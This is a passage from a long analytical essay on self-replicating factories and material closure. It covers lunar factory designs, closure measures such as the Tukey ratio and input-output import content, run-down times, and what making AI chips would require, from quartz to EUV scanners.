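In the group's test circuit, f gives one output if the sum is positive and another if it is negative. Two such neurons steered a small desktop robot around obstacles. The factory would not need a general-purpose processor, but it would have to print a new circuit to run a different program. As of 2017 the group had not printed any electronics.

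The factory also has to recover its reagents, the chemicals that process ore without ending up in the product. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, describes a set of reactions in which the by-products of one step feed another. For example, hydrochloric acid breaks down anorthite, a common lunar mineral, into silica, calcium chloride and aluminium chloride. Heating the aluminium chloride gives back three-quarters of the acid and leaves a compound that becomes aluminium oxide at 400°C. An electric current then turns the oxide into aluminium in a bath of molten calcium chloride from the first step.

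The remaining quarter of the chlorine is in the calcium chloride. Ellery gives a reaction that would recover it as acid, but only at 380 to 500°C and at least 230 times atmospheric pressure, so to recycle all the chlorine, the factory would also have to make a high-pressure vessel. Small leaks matter too, because if the chlorine circulated once a day and 0.1 per cent escaped each time, about 30 per cent would be gone within a year.

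Ellery would import the chlorine as ordinary salt. Lunar soil contains about 30 parts per million of chlorine, according to Shaw, Humbert and colleagues (2021) in *Mineral Processing and Metal Extraction on the Lunar Surface*, so extracting a kilogram would take 33 tons of soil even with perfect recovery. Ellery presents the import as an advantage, because people on Earth could stop the machines from multiplying by withholding salt. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve* (2019), he and A. E. Eiben add a second control, the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium at the lunar south pole. These controls are good reasons to leave a system partly open, but a system that needs imported salt does not have material closure.

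The 2025 paper forecasts 1.5 million factory modules on the Moon after six and a half years. If each needed only 100 kg of imported salt, together they would need 150,000 tons. The forecast also assumes that a 10-ton seed module would produce two more every six months while doubling its own size. That is 60 tons of output a year, or six times the seed's mass. The NASA team had assumed that its seed would make its own mass once a year.

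Even if a self-replicating machine can make every item on its list, it must also produce more than it uses up. Ellery's *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-Replicating Machines* (2024) uses ratios of physical output to physical input to guide the design. The reasoning is that every component requires inputs from earlier stages, including mining, manufacture, assembly and energy. Suppose a cutting tool shapes 50 kg of parts before it wears out, but making its replacement wears out 60 kg of parts elsewhere in the factory. The factory can make the tool, but it loses 10 kg of parts each time it does.

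Nobody has yet measured such ratios in a working lunar plant. Shaw and colleagues concluded that every area of space metallurgy needed significant research before industrial-scale plants would be viable. Lunar soil is full of jagged glass and very abrasive, so equipment may wear out much faster than on Earth.

### RepRap, a printer that makes some of its own parts

Adrian Bowyer started RepRap, an open-source 3D printer project, at the University of Bath. In 2008 one of its printers made the plastic parts for a second working printer. The project has estimated that the machine makes roughly half of its own parts by number, not counting fasteners such as nuts, bolts and washers.

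Leaving fasteners out of the count greatly raises the share of its own parts that a printer makes. Suppose a printer has 50 printed parts, 50 other bought parts and 100 fasteners. It makes 50 per cent of its parts if the fasteners don't count and 25 per cent if they do. The share by mass would probably be low as well, because the printed parts are plastic and many of the others are steel. People also assemble the printer, and the plastic filament it uses is made in a factory.

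According to Ellery, RepRap would still have to make its metal rods, fasteners or glue, motors, electronics and sensors. It would also need a way to assemble them, a vehicle to gather raw material and a source of energy. The plastic parts it already makes are the simplest in the machine, so the remaining half would be much harder to make.

| Design | Boundary | Substrate or starting material | Closure ratio | Imports | Hardware so far |
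|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgue and Hein | One probe | Local material in space | 70% by mass | Chips and other complex parts | None |
| Yordanov and Sotirov | One worker robot | Lunar soil | Up to 95% by mass | Precision parts; the hub is outside the boundary | None; simulation only |
| Metzger and colleagues | All lunar industry | Lunar soil and ice | Rises to 100% | Whole machines at first, later only chips | Field tests of excavators and oxygen plants |
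| Ellery | All self-copying machines on the Moon and their shared mines | Lunar soil and asteroid metal | Close to 100% intended | Salt | Partly printed motors and a two-neuron controller |
| RepRap | One printer | Plastic filament | About half by number, without fasteners | Motors, electronics, metal parts | Working printers |

### Can the simpler machine still do the work?

Using fewer materials makes qualitative closure easier because the factory has fewer kinds of things to make. But it can make quantitative and throughput closure harder, because poorer materials and less efficient machines do less work per kilogram, so the factory has to make more of them.

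Ellery's 2016 design avoided extracting aluminium and proposed kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt, for wires and motor coils. Kovar has roughly 29 times the electrical resistance of copper, although Ellery describes it as highly conductive. A kovar coil would therefore produce roughly 29 times as much heat as a copper coil of the same size carrying the same current, and a motor on the Moon has no air to cool it. Nickel, his other choice, has about four times the resistance of copper. By 2025 he had added aluminium, which has only about 1.6 times the resistance of copper. Aluminium makes much better wire, but producing it requires acid treatment and electrolysis of anorthite.

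Ellery makes the same trade-off in his choice of power plant. The 2025 design uses a reactor based on Magnox, an early British type that runs on natural uranium. He leaves out its beryllium, molybdenum and manganese, but he can't easily do without chromium, so he adds another chain of reactions to extract it. Magnox turns 25 to 30 per cent of its heat into electricity. A later British type reached 40 per cent, but it runs hotter and needs alloys that would be much harder to make on the Moon.

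The simpler machine loses most in computing. Two neurons can avoid obstacles, but assembling a motor, inspecting it and working out why it doesn't turn is much harder. Ellery points out that large networks of such neurons can in principle compute anything a digital computer can. But they would need training, and because his printed circuits have fixed weights, the training would have to happen elsewhere, presumably on ordinary chips.

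Storing the instructions also takes a lot of hardware. William Stevens simulated a machine that builds a copy of itself from ready-made parts. Memory made up 49,152 of its 59,504 parts, or 83 per cent. Ellery proposes the magnetic core memory of early computers, which typically stored each bit in its own small magnetic ring. Freitas and Merkle say that a description of a self-replicating system often takes less than a million bits. Storing a million bits this way would still take a million rings. A 10-ton seed would have only about 100,000 other parts if they averaged 0.1 kg each, as the NASA team assumed. To build two copies every six months, the factory would have to make a ring and thread wires through it about every eight seconds.

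Vacuum tubes can run a factory's simpler controls. Colossus, the British code-breaking computer of the Second World War, had about 2,400 of them, and one BBC transmitter tube ran for more than 232,000 hours. AI would need vastly more tubes, since Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. If a tube weighing one gram and using a tenth of a watt replaced each transistor, the machine would weigh 80,000 tons and draw 8 gigawatts, as much as 4,000 of Ellery's factory modules. It would also be far slower than the chip. Ellery thinks that tubes could become much smaller, but as of 2016 this had not been demonstrated.

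Yordanov and Sotirov avoid the problem by leaving the difficult computing to the hub, which runs on imported processors. Ellery argues that the simplest self-copying machine could later build more complex ones. But to make chips, it would need the pure materials and precise equipment that his design leaves out, so a short list would help only until the factory needed to do difficult computing.

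## What does a closure figure of 95 per cent leave out?

Yordanov and Sotirov's worker robots would be up to 95 per cent lunar material by mass, but a 15 kg robot can't work without the other 750 grams. A closure ratio by mass counts a gram of precision sensor the same as a gram of casing. Other measures treat the missing items differently, so they can rank the same systems differently.

Two imaginary factories each use 100 tons of parts and materials a year, worth $10 million in total and made up of 1,000 kinds. They differ only in their imports. Factory A buys its electronics and bearings, which are light and expensive, and keeps two years' supply in a storeroom. Factory B makes its own electronics and bearings but buys steel plate at $1,000 a ton, and has room for only two weeks' supply.

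| Measure | Factory A | Factory B |
|---|---|---|
| Imports per year | 5 tons, 200 kinds, $4 million | 40 tons, 10 kinds, $40,000 |
| Closure by mass | 95% | 60% |
| Closure by number of kinds | 80% | 99% |
| Closure by value | 60% | 99.6% |
| Run-down time if deliveries stop | 2 years | 2 weeks |

Factory A is ahead by mass and would keep working far longer without deliveries, while Factory B is ahead by number of kinds and by value. None of the four measures shows how hard it would be for either factory to make what it buys. To do that, Factory B would need a steelworks and a source of iron, and Factory A would need a chip plant and everything the plant uses.

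### The Tukey ratio and the hardest part

The NASA report has a name for the missing share, the Tukey ratio. It compares what a system receives from outside over some period with everything it needs in that period to replicate:

Tukey ratio = mass of outside supplies / total mass of inputs

A fully closed system has a Tukey ratio of zero, and 95 per cent closure by mass corresponds to a ratio of 5 per cent. The original version was the inverse, which gives 20 for the same system. Friedman's 25-fold saving in launch mass at 96 per cent closure is a ratio of the original kind.

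The Tukey ratio depends on what counts as an input. Suppose the lunar factory imports 5 of the 100 tons in each copy of itself. The ratio is 5 per cent if the inputs are the finished parts, but only about 0.1 per cent if they are the imports plus the roughly 4,000 tons of soil that the factory processes. Imported chemicals can raise the ratio. A factory that made every part of a 100-ton copy but used up 50 tons of imported acid would have full closure in parts and a Tukey ratio of one-third.

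The Tukey ratio, like NASA's closure curves, counts only mass, so a chip barely affects it. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (Chirikjian, 2022) describes a measure that a single chip can dominate. This "degree of self replication" is the complexity of the whole system divided by the complexity of the most complicated part it receives ready-made. A bacterium, which builds itself from small molecules, might score in the millions. Chirikjian estimates that the self-replicating robots built so far score perhaps in the tens or hundreds, because they assemble modules that people and factories have already made.

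For example, a robot that builds its copy from 10,000 simple parts, each with a complexity of 1, scores 10,000. If the design also needs a ready-made microprocessor with a complexity of a million, the score drops to 1,010,000 / 1,000,000, or 1.01. The microprocessor may weigh a gram, but it accounts for nearly all of the complexity.

Complexity is hard to define. Chirikjian suggests counting a part's solid pieces, adding up the effort or energy needed to make it, or measuring the length of the computer program that would produce it. If pieces are counted, a bare chip is one piece of silicon and scores about the same as a washer, unless the count also allows for its intricate shape. If effort or energy is counted, the chip might score higher than the rest of the robot combined. The measure is useful mainly as a reminder to look at the hardest import rather than the average one.

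Friedman (1996), in *The Space Studies Institute View on Self-Replication*, also thought that how hard it is for a system to copy itself depends on the parts it is supplied with. Copying is relatively easy if the system can find complex subassemblies on a warehouse shelf, and enormously harder if it has to start from minerals. He complained that Lackner and Wendt's paper on desert machines gave at most 1 per cent of its length to the logic of self-replication. He thought the paper showed that the desert had the materials for large solar arrays, if anyone could build the machines.

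### Parts that need machines that need parts

Any machine that designers add to make a missing part has parts of its own, so the list of parts ends only if each kind calls for less than one new kind on average. If that average is m, a list that starts at 1,000 kinds grows to:

1,000 + 1,000m + 1,000m² + … = 1,000 / (1 − m)

The total is only 2,000 kinds if m is 0.5, but 100,000 if m is 0.99.

A design that makes 950 of its 1,000 kinds of part has 95 per cent closure by number. To reach full closure, it must add a total of 50 / (1 − m) kinds, including the 50 already missing. If m is 0.5, that is only 100 kinds, and the gap is easy to close. If m is 0.99, it is 5,000, so the fully closed factory would make 5,950 kinds, of which the original design could make just 16 per cent. The missing parts probably have a higher m than the rest, since designers usually leave out the parts that need the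 most specialised equipment.

In the early rounds, an endless list can look to its designers much like a long one. If m is 0.99, a list that starts at 1,000 kinds reaches about 10,500 after ten rounds of additions and eventually stops near 100,000. If m is 1.01, the list reaches about 11,600 after ten rounds, only about a tenth more, but it never stops growing.

In practice m should fall as the list grows, because a new machine can use bolts, bearings and motors that the factory already makes. Something similar happened with the chemicals in the 1980 design, where later processes increasingly needed chemicals already on the list. Ellery wants standard parts for this reason, and warns that the parts list grows exponentially with the number of unique parts. In the simple formula the growth is only proportional, so doubling the number of kinds at the start doubles the number at the end. The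 list would grow faster if variety also raised m, which is plausible because unusual parts have fewer machines in common.

An older objection holds that the list can't end because machines can make only things simpler than themselves. In the NASA report's example, an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars could make an assembly line. Von Neumann, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, called complication "degenerative" in a system where a machine tool stamps out parts, because the tool is necessarily more complicated than what it makes. If every machine were like this, each would need a more complicated machine to make it.

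People have built lathes, drill presses and milling machines in home workshops using simpler tools. A patient builder can measure, file and adjust a part until it is more accurate than the tools that made it. An automated factory could do the same, but its robots would need the builder's skill.

Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), in *Self-Replicating Systems*, argued that a finite set of machines can make any machine part. As the NASA team reports their reasoning, taking apart every machine in existence would leave a finite number of parts, many of them identical and many of common types, such as shafts, motors and wiring. Machines differ only in which of these parts they contain, how the parts are arranged and what size they are. A finite number of parts takes a finite number of operations to make. Some machines can make more than one kind of part, so there should be fewer operations than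 parts, and fewer machines than operations. The same goes for materials, since one process can yield several, such as silicon and oxygen.

They are right that the set is finite, but their argument gives no limit smaller than every machine on Earth. The claim that there are fewer machines than parts is also doubtful, even though one machine can make many parts, because a single part such as a chip can require many machines. Ellery counts around 30 different processes in a chip plant.

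A finite set of equipment can easily be too big to move. Metzger and colleagues ruled out sending a complete network of robots and industrial equipment to the Moon because its mass would make it unaffordable. They also avoided calling their lunar industry a self-replicator, which they define as something that keeps all of its parts together in one complete set, as no business or industry on Earth does.

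### Tons of equipment for ounces of chips

Closure by mass counts the weight of the missing parts but not the weight of the machinery that would make them. Friedman thought this mattered a great deal for chips, because many tons of equipment produce only a few ounces of them. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the 1980 study, estimates that the lunar factory's electronics plant would have a mass of 7,000 kg and draw perhaps 20 kilowatts.

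Suppose each 100-ton copy of the factory needs 50 kg of chips. If it imports them, its closure by mass can be as high as 99.95 per cent. To make the chips itself, the factory would need a plant weighing 140 times as much as the chips, or 7 per cent of the mass of the whole seed. It would also have to make every part of that plant and every chemical the plant uses.

Friedman called making chips a poor choice "at least early in the evolution" of the system, because the total mass of imported chips rises as the system grows. In this example, the chips for 140 copies weigh as much as the chip plant. Starting from one factory, the number of copies would pass 140 during the eighth doubling, and from then on sending the plant would have taken less launch mass than sending the chips.

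A designer could work out such figures for every part to find the best time to switch. According to Freitas and Merkle, a 2000 workshop run by the US National Science Foundation and NASA recommended research of this kind. For about $2 million, researchers would trace the whole process from mining to finished robots, then calculate the ratio of producer to product, in mass and cost, at each level of closure.

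Freitas and Merkle put the mass ratio for a chip-making machine at about 35,000. They divide several tons by several ounces, so the figure is just the number of ounces in a metric ton. A high ratio isn't always a problem. A baker's oven can weigh a thousand times as much as a loaf and still turn out its own weight in bread within a week or so. The important questions are how long a machine takes to make its own mass in products and whether a smaller machine could do the job.

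Freitas and Merkle calculate that if the chip-making machine finished one chip a minute, it would make its own mass in chips in 24 days. But this assumes that each chip weighs about an ounce for every ton of machine. A large bare chip weighs closer to a gram, so a one-ton machine making one a minute would need a million minutes, or nearly two years.

Freitas and Merkle accept Friedman's conclusion for large machines but not for molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology that would build objects by placing atoms or molecules one at a time. Their example is a microscopic manipulator arm, designed by the engineer Eric Drexler, that would have about 4 million atoms and 50 parts. An arm that made its own parts would therefore have a mass ratio of only about 50. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would handle its own mass in about 4 seconds.

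However, the two ratios measure different things. When a machine makes one of its own average parts, the ratio equals the number of parts it has. A typical car has 3,000 to 4,500 parts, so a machine that complex would have a ratio in the thousands. The figure of 35,000 compares a machine with one of its lightest and most difficult parts. A fairer comparison would use the most difficult thing the arm needs, which might be its control computer.

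The arm is also hypothetical, according to Freitas and Merkle, and their figure of 4 million atoms does not include its base, controls or power supply. They allow about 10 million atoms for an arm with its supporting structures, which would raise the 4 seconds to 10. In 2013 Metzger and colleagues ruled out starting a lunar industry with nanotechnology that could grow like single-celled life, because no such technology existed yet.

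The newsletter that printed Friedman's article also carried a debate about whether self-replicating machines had to be molecular. Tihamer Toth-Fejel had argued that a machine must check the quality of its components, which depends on the quality of their components, and so on down to atoms. The checking can stop there because atoms of the same isotope are identical. Anthony Francis replied that this confused copying with error-free copying, which is impossible anyway, and that a large factory could inspect its parts and reject the bad ones. Francis's answer is convincing, but it adds inspection equipment to the list of things the factory has to make.

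### Imports hidden inside local products

Closure by value can miss imports too, because a locally made product may contain imported parts or depend on imported materials. Economists trace these through input-output analysis, a method that Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. It starts with a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. Here is an imaginary economy with only two industries:

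| Used for each dollar of output | Machines | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| Chips | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Imports | $0.02 | $0.30 |
| Wages, profits and taxes | $0.58 | $0.40 |

The machine industry seems to be 98 per cent closed, since it spends only 2 cents of every dollar on imports. But it also uses 10 cents' worth of chips, which depend heavily on imports, and 30 cents' worth of machines, which contain more chips. Total import content includes all of this. If M is the total import content of a dollar of machines and C is that of a dollar of chips, then:

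M = 0.02 + 0.30M + 0.10C

C = 0.30 + 0.20M + 0.10C

The solution is M ≈ 0.079 and C ≈ 0.351. Total import content is therefore about 8 per cent for machines, nearly four times what their makers import directly, and about 35 per cent for chips. Of the 7.9 cents of imports in a dollar of machines, the machine makers import 2 cents themselves, their immediate suppliers import 3.6 cents and the suppliers' suppliers import 1.4 cents. The rest comes from further back. The immediate suppliers import the most because they include the chip makers, who import heavily. After that the amount shrinks at each step, like the additions to the parts list when m is below 1, because each industry spends well under a dollar on inputs for every dollar of output.

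Once all the inputs have been traced back, the other 92 cents consist of wages, profits and taxes, so closure of 92 per cent by value does not mean that the economy can make 92 per cent of a machine. If the machine makers raised their prices and kept the difference as profit, their closure by value would rise even though they were making the same things from the same imports.

National input-output tables also tend to leave out factory equipment, because they usually record a new machine as an investment, not as an input to the goods it makes. A chip maker could import all of its equipment, and none of it would appear in the total import content of its chips. To measure closure properly, an analyst has to count the wear on that equipment as an input. If a $100 million imported machine lasts ten years, making chips with it uses up about $10 million of imported machinery a year.

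Even a complete total wouldn't show what would happen if the imports stopped. In the two-industry economy, machine output might fall by much more than 8 per cent. If the chip makers couldn't work without an imported chemical, they would stop when they ran out of it, and the machine makers would stop when they ran out of chips.

### How long the stocks last

Run-down time is how long a system keeps working after an outside input stops. For a single input, it is the stock divided by the rate of use:

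run-down time = stock / use per day

If supplies of several inputs stop at once, the whole system can run only until the first essential one runs out. Suppose a factory has 600 spare controllers and uses 2 a day, 900 litres of lubricant and uses 10 a day, and 80 kg of a catalyst and uses 2 kg a day. The controllers would last 300 days and the lubricant 90, but the factory would stop after 40 days, when the catalyst ran out. Buying more controllers wouldn't help. Doubling the stock of catalyst would keep the factory running for 80 days, but stocking more than 90 days' worth wouldn't help, because the lubricant would run out on day 90.

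A system that makes none of its own inputs can still have a long run-down time if it has stockpiled them. Inputs that are hard to store can make the run-down time short even when closure is high. A factory that makes all of its parts but buys its electricity might stop within minutes of a power cut.

Parts already inside working machines are a kind of stock that shrinks as they fail. The IBM failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month give a rough idea of how fast this could happen in a data centre. If every fault permanently disabled a server, half the servers would be lost after about 34 months at the lower rate and 13 or 14 months at the higher one. The real decline would be slower, because technicians could fix some faults without new parts and take working parts from broken servers. Friedman thought such cannibalism might sustain a population of machines but could never let it grow.

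Growth also uses up stocks much faster. If a factory has enough imported chips for ten years at its present rate of use, but its size and chip use both double every year, the stock will last about three years. A stock ten times as large, enough for a century at the present rate, would last about six.

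## What would a system need to make its own chips?

A growing system soon uses up a stock of imported chips, so one meant to run AI indefinitely has to make its own. It needs plants that turn quartz into silicon wafers, a fab (a factory that makes chips on those wafers) for processors, another production line for memory, and a packaging plant to join the two. The machine that prints the finest patterns on the wafers is the hardest to make, and it contains chips itself.

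### From quartz to an AI chip

Quartz consists of silicon and oxygen. An electric furnace heats it with carbon, which carries away the oxygen and leaves silicon that is about 99 per cent pure. Chips need far purer silicon, so a chemical plant converts this silicon into a liquid, distils it and feeds the vapour into a reactor, where pure silicon builds up on hot rods as polysilicon, a mass of many small crystals. A chip needs a single crystal, so a crystal puller melts the polysilicon, touches the surface with a seed crystal and slowly draws out a cylinder, usually 300 mm across. Wire saws cut the cylinder into wafers, and polishing machines make them flat.

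The fab then builds the chip in layers. The table shows the steps that make one layer. It adds polishing and inspection to the list in the 2025 *Strategic report* from ASML, the Dutch company that supplies the most advanced lithography machines, which print patterns with light.

| Step | What happens | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | A thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor forms on the wafer | Deposition chamber |
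| Coating | A light-sensitive liquid, the resist, spreads over the film | Spin coater |
| Patterning | Light projects the pattern onto the resist | Lithography scanner |
| Baking and developing | Heat and chemicals fix the pattern in the resist | Hot plates and developer |
| Etching | Reactive gas eats away the film where no resist covers it | Plasma etcher |
| Doping | Fast ions change the silicon's electrical properties | Ion implanter and annealing furnace |
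| Stripping | The remaining resist comes off | Plasma or wet cleaner |
| Polishing | The surface becomes flat enough for the next layer | Chemical-mechanical polisher |
| Inspection | Sensors look for defects and misaligned layers | Optical and electron-beam inspection tools |

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps and, according to ASML, up to six months from bare wafer to finished chip. A factory meant to copy itself in a year could spend half that time waiting for its first chips, unless it kept a stock of chips for the next copy.

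A factory with every machine in the table could still make almost no working chips, because every step also has to work almost perfectly. If 99.9 per cent of chips survive each of 500 steps, about 61 per cent survive them all, but if only 99 per cent survive each step, fewer than 1 per cent make it through.

AI chips also need fast memory, because a processor running a model repeatedly reads the model's weights, the numbers set in training. Packaging plants grind memory chips thin, stack them and connect the layers through tiny vertical holes filled with metal. They mount several stacks beside the processor on a base with very fine wiring, then seal and test the package. This takes grinders, bonders, moulding presses and testers, as well as more lithography. ASML shipped its first scanner for this kind of packaging in 2025.

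Memory chips and processors need different manufacturing processes, so a system can't make both on one unchanged production line. Even the world economy is short of stacked memory. The Korean company SK Hynix had already sold its whole output for 2026, according to *半导体设备交期翻倍，一石激起千层浪* (俊熹, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the equipment shortage.

### Inside an EUV scanner

The smallest feature that a scanner can print, its critical dimension (CD), depends on the wavelength of its light (λ) and on its numerical aperture (NA), which measures how well the optics gather and focus the light:

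CD = k₁ × λ / NA

The factor k₁ depends on the optics and the process. With a k₁ of 0.35, a standard EUV scanner (wavelength 13.5 nanometres, NA 0.33) can print features of about 14 nanometres. The best older machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, so at the same k₁ they can print features of about 50 nanometres. A fab can print finer patterns with the older machines by splitting each pattern over several exposures, but this adds steps, each of which can ruin chips.

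Light of 13.5 nanometres is very hard to produce. Kaliudis explains the method in *Flashes of light in a vacuum*, written for TRUMPF, the German company that makes the scanner's drive laser. A generator fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber. A weak laser pulse hits each droplet and expands it into a cloud, which is a bigger target. A much stronger pulse then turns the cloud into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. The laser delivers more than 30 kilowatts on average, but the light source produces only a few hundred watts of EUV light.

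A curved mirror collects this light. Lenses and air would absorb it, so the scanner uses mirrors instead of lenses and keeps the light's whole path in a vacuum. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, with each pair about 7 nanometres thick. Each boundary between layers reflects very little light, but the reflections reinforce one another.

Even so, each mirror returns at most 70 per cent of the light, and the light bounces about eleven times on its way to the wafer, according to the newsletter writer Winston. The share that arrives is at most:

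0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

If the source produces 300 watts, about 6 watts reach the wafer. Small flaws in the mirrors can greatly reduce that amount. If a factory's mirrors each reflected 60 per cent of the light instead of 70, more than four-fifths of those 6 watts would be lost, and its scanner would print wafers much more slowly. The factory would have qualitative closure in mirrors but might print too few wafers.

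The pattern is on another mirror, the mask. The scanner prints it strip by strip, moving the mask one way and the wafer the other. The stages that carry them must align each layer with the last to within about a nanometre. ASML's NXE:3800E can process 220 wafers an hour, or one about every 16 seconds.

ASML has 5,100 suppliers, although not all of them contribute to EUV scanners. According to *One machine. One supply chain. No second source*, an online guide to the chip industry, a scanner has roughly 100,000 parts, of which ASML makes about 15 per cent. The guide says that a scanner weighs 165 tons, costs $180 million to $380 million and takes 250 engineers six months to install. *ASML's $400 Million Beast Arrives To Power The Next AI Leap* (Lahiri, 2026) puts the price of ASML's newest type, which has a numerical aperture of 0.55, at about $400 million.

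The count of 100,000 parts can't include every screw, because TRUMPF (2025) reports more than 450,000 parts in its new drive laser alone. The guide presumably counts many assemblies as single parts. A closure ratio based on the number of parts could therefore change severalfold for the same machine, depending on what counts as a part.

Power figures are less certain. The anonymous engineering guide *Design an EUV Lithography Stepper* gives about 1.2 megawatts for a standard scanner and 1.5 for the newest type. A scanner drawing 1.2 megawatts and processing 220 wafers an hour uses about 5.5 kilowatt-hours per wafer on each pass. ASML says it has cut the energy per pass by 57 per cent since 2018.

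### From the drive laser back to chips

The drive laser takes a pulse of a few watts and amplifies it more than 10,000 times. A smaller company, Access Laser, has supplied lasers that produce the starting pulse, according to the trade-news item *EUV laser amplifier system*. Powerful radio waves energize the carbon dioxide gas in TRUMPF's amplifiers.

TRUMPF's subsidiary Hüttinger makes the radio-frequency generators for the company's carbon dioxide lasers (*TRUMPF Hüttinger Acquires HBH Microwave*). *Plasma Power Supplies Inspired by Telecommunication Amplifiers* (Thome, Bock and colleagues, 2017) describes another Hüttinger generator, a 10-kilowatt model for plasma machines. The generator combines the output of eight amplifiers built around silicon power transistors. A processor derived from mobile-phone technology controls it, using a programmable logic chip and converters that digitize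 measurements. Some newer models use silicon carbide transistors, according to Seeman (2024), and those need a different kind of wafer.

The Dutch company Ampleon makes power transistors of this general type, including an 800-watt model developed for uses such as carbon dioxide laser drivers (RF Globalnet, 2025). TRUMPF may buy its transistors elsewhere, but any supplier depends on a wafer fab. *PIP II Workshop* (Dekker, 2022), a presentation by Ampleon's marketing director for the Americas, lists the fab processes behind the company's products.

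The scanner's supply chain leads back to a fab in four levels: the laser, the generator, the transistor and the fab that makes the transistor. That fab needs its own scanners and etchers. The etchers need radio-frequency generators, and TRUMPF says customers use its laser and plasma products in all the major steps of chipmaking. The generators therefore contain chips that fabs make using similar generators.

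Vacuum tubes could replace the power transistors. Dekker considered tubes hard to beat on value for certain applications, even as transistors steadily took over their market. But a tube generator would still need something to control its pulses, and the rest of the scanner would still contain many sensors, motor controllers and computers.

A system also needs chips to make chips, because the software used in manufacturing requires a good deal of computing power. Chipmakers use computer models to find the best scanner settings before production starts, and ASML says that its scanners could not print the finest features without its control software.

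### A loop that can run but is hard to start

A system can reach closure even though it needs chips to build the machines that make chips. Machine tools have long been used to make other machine tools, and chip production can likewise sustain itself if making a scanner uses up fewer chips than the scanner helps to produce.

A lithography scanner can print all the chips it contains in a small fraction of its working life. Suppose that a scanner contains 20,000 chips, that a wafer yields 500 of them and that each wafer needs 40 passes through a scanner. The scanner's own chips then take up 40 wafers, or 1,600 passes. At 220 passes an hour, one scanner could do that printing in a little over seven hours and then print chips for other uses.

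However, this surplus exists only once a system has a working scanner and working chips. A system with neither can't use the loop. It could import a first set of machines or repeat the history of the industry. Engineers made the first integrated circuits around 1960 with equipment that contained none. Those circuits went into better equipment, which made better circuits, and EUV scanners entered mass production about 60 years later. A system that already had all the designs could go faster, but it would still need to build several generations of machines, many of them useful only for making the next generation.

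Importing a seed set of machines would be quicker, and they could last a long time. ASML says that about 95 per cent of the lithography systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, though they need spare parts and servicing to keep running.

During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, ASML's suppliers could not get enough chips to build parts for the chipmaking machines that would have relieved the shortage. Demand for those machines was already 40 to 50 per cent above what ASML could make. ASML's chief executive said the company was in a "daily fight" to secure chips, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Linchpin ASML Joins Carmakers Warning of Vicious Cycle* (2022). The company phoned chip manufacturers to ask for help, and TechSpot reported that some companies were pulling chips out of finished retail products.

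That shortage slowed the industry but did not stop it. Equipment makers need only a small share of the world's chips, so chipmakers can supply them first if they choose to. A small closed system would likewise have to reserve some chips for its chipmaking machines before using the rest for computing.

The main shortage in 2026 is of precision parts. Some equipment makers are waiting up to 40 months for critical components (Wang 2026, *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months*). 俊熹 reports that in late July the five largest equipment suppliers were taking one and a half to two times as long as usual to deliver their main machines. Parts makers need two to three years to expand, and some doubt that AI demand will last. Much of the wait is therefore time spent in a queue, and a system that planned all its own production could avoid some of it.

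ASML is preparing to raise output of its most important machines by about 30 per cent in each of the next two years without building new cleanrooms, according to *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026). At that rate, output would double in about 2.6 years, whereas NASA's lunar factory was supposed to double in one year. Customers have already ordered most of what ASML can build, and Tom's Hardware suggests that it may be close to selling out its 2027 production of standard EUV scanners.

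### NASA's seven-ton chip plant

The estimate that the lunar factory's chip plant would weigh 7,000 kg and draw 20 kilowatts came from a personal communication, and *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* does not list the machines it covers. Today, a single EUV scanner weighs about 24 times as much as that entire plant and draws about 60 times the power. The scanner's drive laser weighs about three times as much as the plant.

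A large modern fab has 1,000 or more production machines and uses on the order of 100 megawatts, about 5,000 times NASA's estimate. Its cleanroom can cover tens of thousands of square metres, while the whole lunar factory was to start as a disc 120 metres across, or about 11,300 square metres.

These comparisons are partly unfair, because a modern fab serves customers all over the world, while the lunar plant had to supply only one small factory. But a fab doesn't shrink in proportion to its output, since it needs at least one of every machine. Suppose a 100-ton factory needs 50 kg of chips a year, which is the mass of about 390 bare 300 mm wafers. If each wafer needed 20 passes through an EUV scanner, the scanner would finish the year's work in about a day and a half.

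The lunar plant would also have made a very different kind of chip. In a chapter on orbital factories, NASA's report concluded that conventional photolithography would not work with lunar materials, because resists consist largely of hydrocarbons and many of the other ingredients are too rare. It proposed lasers, electron beams and ion beams instead.

In their scheme, an ion beam would dope the silicon and a laser would repair the resulting damage to the crystal. Another ion beam would etch the chip at 10 to 300 nanometres a minute in very thin argon gas, and an electron beam would evaporate aluminium for the wiring. The silicon could grow as a thin film on spinel, a mineral that is plentiful on the Moon. The Moon's vacuum would help, because ion and electron beams need one. The circuit boards could be slabs of basalt.

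The chapter expresses the hope that such beams would eventually produce features smaller than a micrometre, but it does not specify the number of transistors per chip or the number of chips the plant would make. Commercial chips of the time were much simpler than such small features would allow. Intel's 8086 processor, from 1978, had about 29,000 transistors and features of around 3 micrometres. One Nvidia H100 has as many transistors as about 2.8 million 8086s.

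The chapter also rejects chemical etching partly because hydrofluoric and sulphuric acid would be hard to supply in quantity from lunar soil, which conflicts with the same report's plan for a lunar factory whose chemical sector was supposed to depend on both acids. A chip plant might need little of either, but the conflict suggests that nobody had designed the plant and the chemical sector together. The estimate of seven tons is therefore best read as a guess about a plant for simple control chips.

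### Older generations of chip

A system could avoid EUV by making older types of chip. ASML sold 535 lithography systems in 2025, and according to Winston only 48 were EUV machines. Even in advanced chips, the older machines print most of the layers. The features in this table assume a k₁ of 0.35 and typical optics:

| Light source | Wavelength (nm) | NA | Smallest feature in one exposure (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
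| Tin plasma (EUV) | 13.5 | 0.33 | 14 |
| Argon fluoride laser, with water between lens and wafer | 193 | 1.35 | 50 |
| Krypton fluoride laser | 248 | 0.93 | 93 |
| Mercury lamp | 365 | 0.65 | 197 |

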